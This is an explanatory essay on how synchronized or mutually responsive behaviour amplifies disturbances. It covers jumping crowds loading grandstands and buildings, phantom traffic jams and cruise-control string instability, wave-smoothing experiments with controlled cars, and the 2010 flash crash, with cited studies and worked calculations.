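In 1852, Scientific American's *Suspension Bridges* summarised a mathematical case for the rule, a paper by J. H. Rohrs on the oscillations of hanging chains. Rohrs concluded that troops tramping in time were "dangerous in the extreme" to a bridge, because their rhythm might match one of its natural vibrations, but that ordinary loads crossing a long bridge at an ordinary pace, without tramping, would not noticeably shake it.

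Breaking step reduces the first of these dangers. By the square-root rule, 60 men with random timing push about as hard as 8 men in step, and 483 men about as hard as 22. Their paces also differ, so only part of the push comes at the rate that moves the deck most. Breaking step does nothing for a bad bolt or a rusty cable, and the public had no reason to do it. At Broughton, the rebuilt bridge was propped up with temporary piles when crowds were due, particularly for the Manchester races.

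The rule about breaking step could not have prevented the sway of the Millennium Bridge. Belykh and colleagues describe the rule as a way to keep marching from resonating with a bridge's up-and-down vibration. An ordinary crowd has no common step to break, and a deck that moves sideways biases people's pushes whatever their timing. This bias comes from their efforts to stay upright, which an order could not have stopped.

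## Crowds jumping on grandstands and floors

Music and chanting at concerts and football matches set a rhythm for thousands of people, as an officer or a drum does for marching soldiers. These crowds often jump, which loads a structure much more heavily than marching does. The force from someone jumping rises and falls by about 160 percent of their weight, compared with the 40 percent assumed for marching men in the Broughton example.

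### The load from one jumper

A jumper pushes on the floor in pulses, one for each landing and take-off, and exerts no force while in the air. Over a whole jump the force must average out at body weight, so the shorter the contact with the floor, the harder the push. If the pulse has the shape of half a sine wave,

highest force ÷ body weight = π ÷ (2 × contact ratio)

The contact ratio is the share of each cycle that the feet spend on the floor. Appelman (2022), in *Dynamic Interaction Between Event Deck Structures and a Jumping Crowd*, gives typical ratios of two thirds for low-impact aerobics, one half for high-impact aerobics and one third for normal jumping. The corresponding peak forces are 2.4, 3.1 and 4.7 times body weight.

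To find out whether a structure will resonate, engineers split the pulses into smooth waves, called harmonics, at one, two, three and more times the jumping rate:

force = body weight × (1 + a₁ × first wave + a₂ × second wave + a₃ × third wave + …)

The 1 is the jumper's steady weight, and each a is the size of a wave as a multiple of that weight. *Belasting door springende mensen op tribunes* (Bronkhorst, Weijs and colleagues, 2025), a review of jumping loads for the Dutch research institute TNO, reproduces formulas that fit tests on real jumpers. For one person, the formulas give a values of 1.61, 0.94 and 0.44 for the first three harmonics. Someone jumping twice a second therefore also pushes at 4 and 6 hertz, and can make a stand resonate even if it is much too stiff to resonate at 2 hertz.

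Many stands are in that range. In *Human structure interaction during rhythmic bobbing*, Dougill and Wright put the usual vertical frequencies of cantilever grandstands, which have no supports under the front edge, at 2.5 to 6.5 hertz and the rhythm of crowds at 1.5 to 3 hertz. According to Bronkhorst and colleagues, groups that jump together are comfortable in a narrower range, between 1.8 and 2.3 hertz, and lose their common rhythm above that. The second harmonic of their jumping then falls between 3.6 and 4.6 hertz and the third between 5.4 and 6.9 hertz. Together, these harmonics cover about half the frequency range of cantilever stands.

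### How well a crowd keeps time

Without a beat, jumpers drift out of time with each other. Two people whose rates differ by 2 percent are half a cycle apart after 25 jumps, and their pushes then largely cancel. With music or a drum to follow, someone who lands late can hurry the next jump, so timing errors do not build up.

People still keep time only roughly. Georgiou, Racic and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination of groups jumping to popular music beats*, measured 15 people jumping to pop and rock songs. They found no strong synchronization with any song, and a moderate level with beats of 2 to 3 hertz. Poor timing weakens the higher harmonics most. A landing 50 milliseconds late is a tenth of a cycle out at 2 hertz, but three tenths out at 6 hertz. In the formulas that Bronkhorst and colleagues reproduce, the harmonics for a group of p people are

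a₁ = 1.61 ÷ p^0.082, a₂ = 0.94 ÷ p^0.24 and a₃ = 0.44 ÷ p^0.31

The formulas cover groups of up to 64 people. At that size, the first harmonic is 71 percent of its size for a single jumper, the second is 37 percent and the third is 28 percent.

The formulas would mislead for much larger crowds, because they imply that each person's share of the load eventually shrinks to nothing. Another formula in the same review divides the load into a part that everyone shares, because they follow the same beat, and a random part. Only the random part cancels by the square-root rule. Tests by Li, Ji and Chen (2018) in *Determination of the dynamic load factors for crowd jumping* support this. They recorded 48 people jumping at 1.5 to 3.5 hertz and found that the loss from poor timing levels off in crowds of more than 48.

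The table applies the values for 64 people to 1,000 jumpers who each weigh 85 kilograms, the average for a Dutch man, and jump twice a second. One kilonewton (kN) is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.

| Size of the wave, in kN | Perfect time | Measured coordination | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmonic, 2 hertz | 1,340 | 950 | 42 |
| Second harmonic, 4 hertz | 780 | 290 | 25 |
| Third harmonic, 6 hertz | 370 | 100 | 12 |

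People's poor timing removes less than a third of the main wave, whereas having no common beat would remove 97 percent. The middle column is still a high estimate for a real crowd because it assumes that everybody jumps. Engineers recorded 33 peak values while crowds jumped on Dutch stands during football matches. The stand bent 1.4 to 2.6 times as far as it would have if the same people had stood still.

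### People who stay still

A person who sits or stands on a shaking floor can help reduce its vibration. The body lags behind the floor's movement and its soft tissues absorb energy, so it behaves like a weight on a spring with a shock absorber. Ellis and Ji (1997), in *Human–structure interaction in vertical vibrations*, observed this on a cantilevered stand at Twickenham, the rugby stadium in London. The empty stand had one clear lowest frequency. With seated spectators it had two, one above and one below the original, and significantly more damping. If the crowd had added only dead weight, the stand would have kept a single lowest frequency, but at a lower value.

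A paper in *Modal Analysis Topics, Volume 3* models a standing crowd as a mass with a natural frequency of 6 hertz and 35 percent damping. Bronkhorst and colleagues cite much lower damping, from 1.3 to 4.7 percent, measured on parts of 11 stands. Suppose a stand has a natural frequency of 4 hertz and 2 percent damping, and the people standing still on it have a tenth of its moving mass. In the paper's model, their bodies add about 2 percentage points of damping, which halves the bounce at resonance. If they start jumping to the beat, the stand loses that damping and their jumping also pushes on it.

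### The Goffert stadium, Nijmegen, 2021

On 17 October 2021, the football club Vitesse won at its local rival NEC, and its supporters celebrated with the players by jumping in unison. Part of the concrete stand gave way beneath them, but a container under the stand broke their fall and nobody was hurt, according to DutchNews' *Investigation into collapse of stand at NEC Nijmegen's stadium after match* (2021).

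*Instorting tribune-element de Goffert* (Middelkoop, 2021) presented the first findings of Royal HaskoningDHV, the engineering firm that investigated the collapse. The 93 people were on a single precast concrete element, which carried the first three rows and broke. Even without jumping, their weight of about 400 kilograms per square metre equalled the element's entire design load. According to Bronkhorst and colleagues' summary of the firm's later report, jumping raised the load to about 9 kN per square metre, against a design load of 4 kN. The load with jumping was about 2.3 times the people's weight, within the range measured at other Dutch matches.

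The investigators ruled out resonance as a main cause because the crowd jumped at about 2 hertz, far below the element's natural frequency of about 10 hertz. By the resonance formula, a force repeated at a fifth of the natural frequency moves a structure only about 4 percent further than the same force applied steadily. The later report qualified this slightly by listing cracking among the reasons for the high load, because cracked concrete is less stiff and so responds more to jumping. It still named the coordinated jumping as the most important reason.

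As at Broughton and Angers, the structure was also weaker than it should have been. The designers had spread the steel reinforcement evenly, although the front row had to withstand much more tension than the third. Middelkoop blames the collapse on both the overload and this mistake. The lowest elements of the stand had hundreds of unrepaired cracks and dozens of old, repaired ones, which showed that high loads had occurred before.

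### The TechnoMart tower, Seoul, 2011

At about 10 in the morning on 5 July 2011, a 39-storey tower in Seoul shook for 10 to 15 minutes and its occupants evacuated. Chung, Park and Woo (2016), in *Vertical Shaking Accident and Cause Investigation of 39-story Office Building*, recall that an emergency inspection judged the structure safe, while press reports speculated about sinking foundations, wind and the climate. Another suspected cause was an exercise class in a 12th-floor gym. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2011) dismissed this idea, arguing that the exercise was random and could not have reinforced the building's movement, and suggested looking at structural fatigue first.

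Chung's team tested the idea by repeating the class in front of journalists. According to The Express Tribune's *Gym workout caused tremor at Seoul building*, 17 middle-aged people did Tae Bo, a mixture of aerobics, boxing and martial arts, to the pop song "The Power", and the building shook in a similar way. Some participants felt it roll more strongly than others did. *Global vertical mode vibrations due to human group rhythmic movement* reports further measurements comparing the gym with a cinema that had special motion effects. These showed that the whole tower has a vertical natural frequency of 2.7 hertz and that the group's rhythmic movements made it resonate.

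Seventeen people weigh little more than a tonne, but at 2.7 hertz they deliver about 1,600 pushes in ten minutes. If the tower's damping was 1 percent, the bounce would have nearly reached its full size within about 20 seconds. The re-enactment proves that such a class could shake the tower, but not that it did so on 5 July. It also answers the objection in The Korea Times, because people exercising to a song don't move at random.

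SBS Star reports a similar case in another Seoul building. After a two-month investigation, the Architectural Institute of Korea attributed the building's tremors to SM Entertainment performers practising synchronized choreography.

### A concert in Los Angeles, 2023

Taylor Swift's concert at SoFi Stadium on 4 August 2023 had an audience of about 70,000. Caltech's *Swifties "Shake It Off" and Help Seismologists Solve Mystery* describes how researchers placed sensors in the stadium and used seismic stations up to about six miles away. They identified 43 of the 45 songs in the recordings. "Shake It Off" released the most energy, equal over the whole song to a magnitude 0.85 earthquake. At any one moment, the shaking was closer to magnitude −2.

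Seismologists had disagreed about whether such tremors come from the loudspeakers or the audience. In *Shake to the Beat*, Tepp, Stubailo and colleagues found that the tremors' frequencies matched the beats of the songs, as they would with either source. To tell the two apart, Tepp played a song through a loudspeaker next to a sensor and then jumped to it. The harmonics appeared only with the jumping. A separate study of Swift's Seattle concerts compared the sound check, the main concert and an acoustic set, and also concluded that the crowd causes the strongest shaking, according to Eos.

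The danger can't be judged from the number of people alone, because it also depends on what they are doing and how the structure responds. The concert in Los Angeles continued while 70,000 people shook the stadium, but the movement of 17 people in Seoul led to the evacuation of a tower.

### Rules for stiffness and strength

Designers can prevent resonance by making a stand stiff enough to keep its natural frequency above the harmonics that matter. Bronkhorst and colleagues report that the British annex to the European loading standard sets this limit at 8.4 hertz for vertical vibration and 4 hertz for horizontal. The vertical limit is three times 2.8 hertz, which an older British guide gave as the fastest rate at which a group can jump. If a stand's natural frequencies are above these limits, designers can treat a jumping crowd as a larger steady load instead of calculating the vibrations.

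Typical cantilever stands fall well short of 8.4 hertz. Britain has separate advice for them in the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Dynamic performance requirements for permanent grandstands subject to crowd action* (2008), which the Institution was still selling in June 2026. It recommends a natural frequency above 1.5 hertz for the sideways sway of a whole stand. For vertical movement, the required frequency is higher for lively concerts than for ordinary matches. Parkhouse and Ward explain in *Design charts for the assessment of grandstands subject to dynamic crowd action* that a stand that fails the guidance's simpler test, Route 1, may still pass a more rigorous calculation. Engineers can also use that calculation to see how much keeping some rows empty would help.

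Stiffness alone would not have saved the stand in Nijmegen. At about 10 hertz, its element was already above the British limit, but it was not strong enough. The Dutch design loads dated from a 1989 TNO report, which assumed that a dense crowd standing still weighs most heavily on a floor, because people in a larger group move less vigorously. Bronkhorst and colleagues traced this assumption partly to tests with one to four people, whose author had said explicitly that it did not hold for jumping on the spot. They propose these loads for parts of new stands:

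| Design load, in kN per square metre | No coordinated jumping | Coordinated jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with fixed barriers, up to 4 people per square metre | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Rows without them, up to 5 people per square metre | 5.0 | 8.5 |

Adding a quarter more people increases the load by about a quarter, but jumping together increases it by at least 70 percent. A headcount limit alone would not account for this larger effect, so the rules also depend on the type of event.

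When habits change, the type of event can be a poor guide to how a crowd will move. In 2000, British researchers thought that football crowds hardly coordinated their movements, even after a goal. Since then, groups of fanatical fans called ultras have spread, and their leaders use drums and loudspeakers to get whole sections jumping together. The Eindhoven club PSV halved the capacity of its away section because the structure might not withstand the jumping, according to Cursor's *Jumping supporters in the PSV stadium*.

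Bronkhorst and colleagues prefer strengthening stands to banning jumping. When owners cannot strengthen an old stand, they advise targeting whatever coordinates the crowd, such as the drums and the leader's instructions. For concerts at stadiums like Feyenoord's in Rotterdam, they recommend measuring the vibrations and turning down the bass or stopping the video screens when the movement reaches a preset limit.

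## Traffic jams that no single driver causes

Each driver on a motorway mostly watches the car ahead and tries to keep a sensible distance from it, with no shared signal to coordinate them all. Yet a line of careful drivers can bring itself to a standstill on an open road. This is called a phantom jam, because drivers who reach the front find no accident, roadworks or narrow stretch that could explain it.

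### Twenty-two cars on a circle

The physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues deliberately produced a phantom jam. According to the Institute of Physics' announcement, *An accident?* (2008), they put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 kilometres an hour. Traffic flowed freely at first, but then small changes of speed spread round the circle and led to brief standstills. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the cars ran evenly for about ten minutes before the jam appeared.

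Each car had about 10.5 metres of track, including its own length. If the cars were 4 metres long, the gaps between them were about 6.5 metres, which a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers in 0.8 seconds.

Every car was going forwards, but the jam travelled backwards round the circle because cars left its front one at a time while others joined the back. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, a jam moved backwards at about 20 kilometres an hour, much like jams on real expressways. A jam would move at that speed if the stopped cars' front bumpers were 8 metres apart and each driver set off about 1.4 seconds after the one ahead.

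The circle is good evidence that jams can form without a bottleneck, because it had none. Some traffic engineers maintain that every jam has one, and that people who report phantom jams have not looked far enough along the road. *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems*, a review from 2000, provides some evidence of phantom jams on real roads. It describes a series of aerial photographs of a multi-lane highway in which a jam forms for no obvious reason, moves backwards and later dissolves. But the review also notes that most jams occur at bottlenecks, so phantom jams may be a small part of everyday congestion.

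### The density at which jams appear

In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues looked for the point at which smooth traffic breaks down. They marked out a 314-metre circuit on the floor of the Nagoya Dome, an indoor baseball stadium, and had students drive between 10 and 40 cars of the same model round it, again aiming for 30 kilometres an hour. A laser scanner in the middle recorded each car's position five times a second. The table gives the results from the sessions they analysed.

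| Cars on the circuit | Cars per kilometre | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 32 to 80 | Smooth |
| 28 to 30 | 89 to 96 | Smooth at some times, jammed at others |
| 32 to 34 | 102 to 108 | Jammed |

The estimated critical density on the circuit was between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. On a Japanese expressway, where free-flowing traffic averages 120 kilometres an hour, it is about 25. The two figures are fairly consistent, because free-flowing cars on the circuit travelled at about 40 kilometres an hour, and a car going three times as fast needs about three times the distance.

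At the densities in the middle row, traffic could either flow or jam. The 2008 circle had 96 cars per kilometre, which is within this range and may explain why its traffic flowed evenly for ten minutes before it jammed. A road can carry more than a safe number of cars for a while, just as a bridge can stay steady for a while with more than its critical number of walkers.

Tadaki and colleagues left out most of the sessions from the first of their two days, when the drivers were extremely cautious and their speeds did not vary more as the circuit filled up. Leaving them out makes the critical density look more exact than it is. The omitted sessions suggest that the density at which traffic breaks down depends on how people drive as well as on the road.

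*An accident?* notes that if engineers could estimate the critical density for a toll road, the operator could admit only as many cars as the road can carry without jamming.

### A model of one driver following another

Traffic researchers explain these jams with car-following models, which are equations for how a driver responds to the car ahead. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set out one of the simplest, the optimal velocity model:

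dv/dt = a × [V(h) − v]

Here v is the car's speed, dv/dt is its acceleration, and h is the gap to the car ahead. V(h) is the speed the driver considers right for that gap. V(h) rises with the gap and levels off at the speed limit. The driver speeds up when the car is going slower than V(h) and slows down when it is going faster, and the number a measures how quickly. A driver with an a of 1 per second makes up about two thirds of any difference within one second, while a driver with an a of 0.5 per second takes two seconds to do the same.

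Smooth traffic becomes unstable in this model when

V'(h) > a ÷ 2

V'(h), the slope of V(h), is how much the driver's preferred speed changes for each metre of gap. If a driver keeps a fixed time gap, for example by staying 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, the slope is 1 divided by the time gap. Under the rule, traffic then becomes unstable when the driver's adjustment time, 1 ÷ a, is longer than half the time gap. For example, drivers who need one second to adjust have to stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead to keep traffic stable.

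These jams form because drivers overshoot when they slow down. When a car slows slightly, the driver behind takes a moment to match its speed, and the gap shrinks in the meantime. That driver then has to go slower than the car ahead for a while to reopen the gap, so the next driver has a larger drop in speed to respond to. The overshoot is larger when drivers react slowly, because the gap shrinks further before they adjust. It is also larger in dense traffic, because losing a metre matters more when the gap is short, so drivers correct more sharply.

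Light traffic is stable because drivers with plenty of room travel at the speed limit, and a slightly smaller gap doesn't change the speed they want. Some models predict that very dense traffic is stable too, because everyone crawls along at an even pace. The 40 cars in the Nagoya Dome did move evenly, but that session was on the first day, when drivers were cautious, and Tadaki and colleagues were not sure that it confirmed the prediction.

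### Gains that multiply along a lane

String instability is the growth of a speed disturbance as it passes from each car to the one behind. Each car's gain is its change in speed divided by that of the car ahead, and the gains multiply along the lane. If the first car slows by 1 metre per second and every driver behind has a gain of 1.1, the first follower slows by 1.1 metres per second, the second by 1.21 and the twentieth by 6.7. With a gain of 0.95, the same initial slowdown shrinks to 0.36 metres per second by the twentieth follower.

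None of these drivers does anything that looks dangerous. A driver who slows by 1.1 metres per second behind a car that slows by 1 is braking only slightly too much. But if every driver slowed by 10 per cent more than the car ahead, the drop in speed would reach 30 metres per second after 36 cars, enough to stop traffic moving at 108 kilometres an hour.

A bridge has a critical number of walkers because they all push on the same deck. On a road, the spacing of the cars determines whether a disturbance grows, and how large it becomes depends on the number of cars in the line.

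The car-following model gives the gain directly. When the car ahead repeatedly slows down and speeds up, the driver's response follows the resonance formula for a bridge deck under marching soldiers, with a damping fraction of

c = ½ × √(a ÷ V'(h))

If c is below 0.71, or equivalently V'(h) > a ÷ 2, the driver amplifies oscillations at some frequencies. The table shows the largest gain for drivers who take one second to adjust.

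| Time gap, in seconds | V'(h), per second | Largest gain per car | A variation of 1 m/s after 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Does not grow |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Does not grow |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 1.9 m/s |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 18 m/s |

Shortening the gap between cars from 2.0 to 1.5 seconds has a modest effect. Shortening it to 1.0 second turns a barely noticeable variation into stop-and-go traffic. These figures show the pattern but are not forecasts for a real road, because real drivers also watch the speed of the car ahead and the brake lights beyond it, which steadies their driving.

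### Tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver on a clear road and a chosen gap behind another car. Lee and colleagues note that manufacturers have designed it mainly for safety and comfort, not for the flow of traffic. It therefore may not prevent phantom jams, even though it measures gaps precisely and never gets distracted.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, all widely available in the United States. Each car, with its cruise control on, followed a lead car that changed speed according to a set plan. After more than 1,200 miles of driving, they fitted a car-following model to each system and used it to calculate whether a disturbance would grow. They found that it would for all seven cars, at both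 the shortest and longest gap settings.

They confirmed the result for one model with a line of eight cars. The lead car slowed from 50 miles an hour to 44. Seven identical cars followed at the shortest gap setting, and each braked harder than the one in front. The last car slowed to below 25 miles an hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 miles an hour to 25 over seven cars, an average increase by a factor of about 1.23 per car.

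The model that they fitted has one more term than the optimal velocity model:

dv/dt = a × [V(h) − v] + b × (speed of the car ahead − v)

The system responds to the other car's speed as well as to the gap, and b is the strength of its response to speed. Without sensor delay, traffic would become unstable when V'(h) exceeds a ÷ 2 + b. For the car in the eight-car test, the fitted values give a V'(h) of 1.22 at the shortest gap setting, against a limit of 0.36. At the longest setting, V'(h) falls to 0.49, but the limit also falls, to 0.18, because the system responds more gently. Keeping a longer distance slows the growth but does not stop it.

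The seven models differed widely. In simulations at the shortest setting, one fell below its minimum speed or closed the gap completely in any line of more than four cars, while another did neither in lines of 15. The simulations may be too optimistic, because they predicted that the last of the eight cars would slow only to about 34 miles an hour.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues had earlier found the same instability in a 2015 luxury electric car (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, 2019). They added that even an unstable system can damp some disturbances in a line of moderate length. Human drivers are unstable too, and the 2018 systems may enlarge disturbances less than people do. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues left that comparison for later work, so the tests do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse.

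The instability depends on the system's design. Systems that keep a fixed distance in metres are always unstable unless the cars communicate with each other, but engineers have designed systems that keep a fixed time gap and damp disturbances. A buyer could not tell the difference by trying one car on an empty road, because the fault appears only when a car ahead changes speed.

### One controlled car on a ring

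A jam can form when every car slightly amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead, which means each has a gain slightly above 1. A single car with a gain far below 1 can cancel the amplification from many others. It does this by keeping its speed nearly constant, letting the gap ahead widen when the car in front speeds up and shrink when that car slows down. It covers the same distance in the same time as the cars around it, with less braking.

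Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track of 260 metres. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead as if in rush-hour traffic and to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth the traffic. Waves appeared within one to three minutes. The researchers let them continue for at least 45 seconds, then changed how one car drove.

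They used a different method in each of three experiments. In the first, a computer held the car to a speed that an observer had chosen, unless safety required it to go slower. In the second, a trained human driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In the third, the computer worked out the target speed itself by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about the time of one lap. The table compares traffic before the change with the best period afterwards.

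| | Computer, speed chosen by observer | Trained human driver | Computer, speed from own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in speed, in m/s | 3.31 to 0.64 | 2.36 to 1.19 | 3.85 to 1.74 |
| Fuel, in litres per 100 km | 24.6 to 14.1 | 21.8 to 17.0 | 29.0 to 20.9 |
| Hard braking, per car per km | 8.58 to 0.12 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.66 to 2.47 |
| Cars passing per hour | 14% more | 10% more | 3% fewer |

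The second experiment shows that the effect depends only on how the car is driven, not on automation. The target speed also mattered. In the first experiment, the wave almost vanished when the controlled car aimed for the traffic's average speed of 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and having to slow down, and the wave came back. The wave faded when they lowered the target and returned when they switched the control off.

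This sequence is strong evidence that the one car caused the improvement. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because each experiment was run only once and the table shows the best period of each. A single-lane ring is also an easy place to control traffic, because nobody can overtake or fill the gap, and a wave that gets past the controlled car comes round to it again.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

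Several universities and car manufacturers put 100 modified cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to find out whether the method works on an open road. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). The motorway carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go waves in most rush hours. Along a 4.2-mile stretch, 276 cameras recorded the path of every vehicle.

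In the system Lee and colleagues describe, a central computer estimated the traffic ahead and recommended a speed for each stretch of road. It combined commercial traffic data about three minutes old with reports the test cars sent every second. In 97 of the 100 cars, a program then adjusted the car's own adaptive cruise control by electronically pressing its speed and gap buttons. The manufacturer's safety functions stayed in place.

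The program had learned to do this in a simulation by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting itself to earn a higher score. The score fell if the simulated car accelerated or braked sharply, strayed from the recommended speed or left too small or too large a gap. It also fell as the average fuel use of the simulated cars rose, including those behind, so the program could earn a higher score by preventing waves that would not affect its own car. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call the test the largest of its kind as of 2023.

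In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) measured how one of the 100 cars affected the traffic around it. The car, a Toyota RAV4, used a control method that its designers had derived mathematically rather than a learned one. At each moment it calculated three accelerations: one that would keep it safe if the car ahead braked to a stop, one that would bring it to its target speed, and one that anticipated the next move of the car ahead. It then used the lowest of the three.

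On 16 November, the controlled car met a stop-and-go wave in the third of four lanes. Hayat and colleagues compared the speeds of cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of it with those of cars up to 400 metres behind. The standard deviation was 4.4 metres per second ahead of the car and 3.1 behind it, a 52 percent reduction in variance. In the far left lane, which had no controlled car to damp it, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

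| Cars included, by distance behind the controlled car | Variance of speed, compared with cars ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | 58% lower |
| Up to 600 m | 52% lower |
| Up to 1,000 m | 22% lower |
| Up to 1,400 m | 5% higher |

The waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car, as expected from string instability. Human drivers with gains above 1 amplify the small remaining variations into new waves. The measurement comes from one car and one wave, and traffic ahead of a car can differ from traffic behind it for other reasons, so the 52 percent is a rough indication of what such a car can do.

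*Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) summarises the reported results of the whole test as smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses recordings from the test's cameras to generate more than 500,000 vehicle paths through real waves. It estimates the emissions that smoothing could save, not what the 100 cars achieved. Smoother flow does not help if more people want to use a road than it can carry. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician at Temple University who helped to lead the project, said in 2022 that such cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would make journeys steadier and save fuel.

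### How many controlled cars a road needs

A simple calculation shows roughly what share of cars must be controlled to keep disturbances from growing. Suppose each human driver has a gain of 1.1 and each controlled car lets through 15 percent of a disturbance. Nineteen human drivers enlarge a dip about sixfold, and one controlled car then reduces it to slightly below its original size, so one controlled car in 20, or 5 percent, is just enough. The required share would be one in 39 with a human gain of 1.05, and one in 10 with the gain of 1.23 from the cruise-control test.

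Stern and colleagues concluded from the ring experiment that controlling less than 5 percent of cars would be enough to smooth traffic. On Interstate 24, Hayat and colleagues expected the 100 controlled cars to make up only 1 to 3 percent of traffic. If each controlled car smooths about 600 metres of its own lane, and a congested lane holds 40 to 60 cars per kilometre, smoothing the whole lane would require controlling about 3 to 4 percent of its cars.

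That figure assumes the equipped cars are evenly spaced in every lane, which would not happen with ordinary owners. If 4 percent of cars had the equipment and entered the road at random, more than a third of all stretches of 25 cars would contain none. In practice, the share would have to be higher, or the equipped cars would have to spread themselves out.

### Lane changes and weak incentives

A car needs room ahead to keep a steady speed through a wave. If the car in front travels 5 metres per second below the average for 20 seconds, the controlled car needs an extra 100 metres of gap to avoid slowing down. Other drivers in a dense lane will move into that gap. Each one shortens it and may force the controlled car to brake, which starts a new disturbance.

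The engineers on Interstate 24 dealt with cars cutting in in several ways. Lee and colleagues describe a program for cars that controlled their acceleration directly. It detects a sudden drop in the gap ahead, checks whether the situation is safe and, if so, softens the braking. In one example, a car cut in 65 metres ahead and the program smoothed the response for 2.9 seconds. It cannot help when a car cuts in very close. In the car that Hayat and colleagues studied, a close cut-in could switch the control off, and the driver then had to open a new gap by hand before switching it back on.

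*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes cars that respond to traffic both ahead and behind, and suggests that drivers would then have less reason to overtake. But for simplicity it analyses a single lane, and it leaves lane changes and overtaking to future work.

The driver who leaves the gap gets a smoother ride and probably saves some fuel, but most of the benefit goes to the cars behind. Each car that moves in ahead delays the driver by about one time gap, or two seconds, so even 30 in one journey would add only a minute. The delay feels longer because the driver sees all 30 cars but can't see that a jam has been prevented half a kilometre behind. Manufacturers have a similar problem, because a customer on a test drive can judge how comfortable the cruise control is but not how it affects the twentieth car back.

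## Flash crashes in financial markets

A flash crash is a sudden fall in market prices followed by a rapid recovery. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement. A trader who sells moves a price that traders across the market watch, so thousands of them can respond at once.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A market maker is a trader who offers to buy and sell, and earns the small difference between the two prices. Liquidity is the amount people can trade without moving the price much, and it limits price swings roughly as damping limits the swaying of a bridge. High-frequency traders use programs to place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, and they rarely hold anything for long.

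The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed worsening economic news from Europe and said that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

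The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened next in a joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was designed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

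At first, other traders absorbed the sales. Some were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. The table combines times from the joint report, *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), and testimony by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange.

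| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The steep fall begins; the E-mini loses nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
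| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sell for one cent |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level before the steep fall |

During the 14-second burst, the fast traders mostly sold contracts to each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. Waddell & Reed's program sold faster as volume rose. At its rate of 9 percent of volume, 27,000 trades would have called for it to sell about 2,400 contracts. When the exchange paused trading, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

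Trading in individual shares was most disrupted after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if a price falls to a given level. Falling prices triggered these orders when few real buyers remained, and some were matched with placeholder offers that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

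### A fall that causes further sales

Suppose that a fall in price triggers sales, which cause a further fall g times as large. Here g is the gain, and the successive falls add up as the walkers' responses did on the bridge:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 1 or more, the price in the model falls without limit. In a real market, prices eventually fall low enough to attract buyers, which reduces g.

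The gain is how much people sell after a 1 percent fall, multiplied by how far each sale moves the price. The figures below are illustrative.

| Net sales triggered by a 1% fall | Further fall for each $100 million sold | g | Where a first fall of 1% ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.25% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| $200 million | 0.25% | 0.5 | 2% |
| $360 million | 0.25% | 0.9 | 10% |
| $200 million | 0.5% | 1.0 | No floor |

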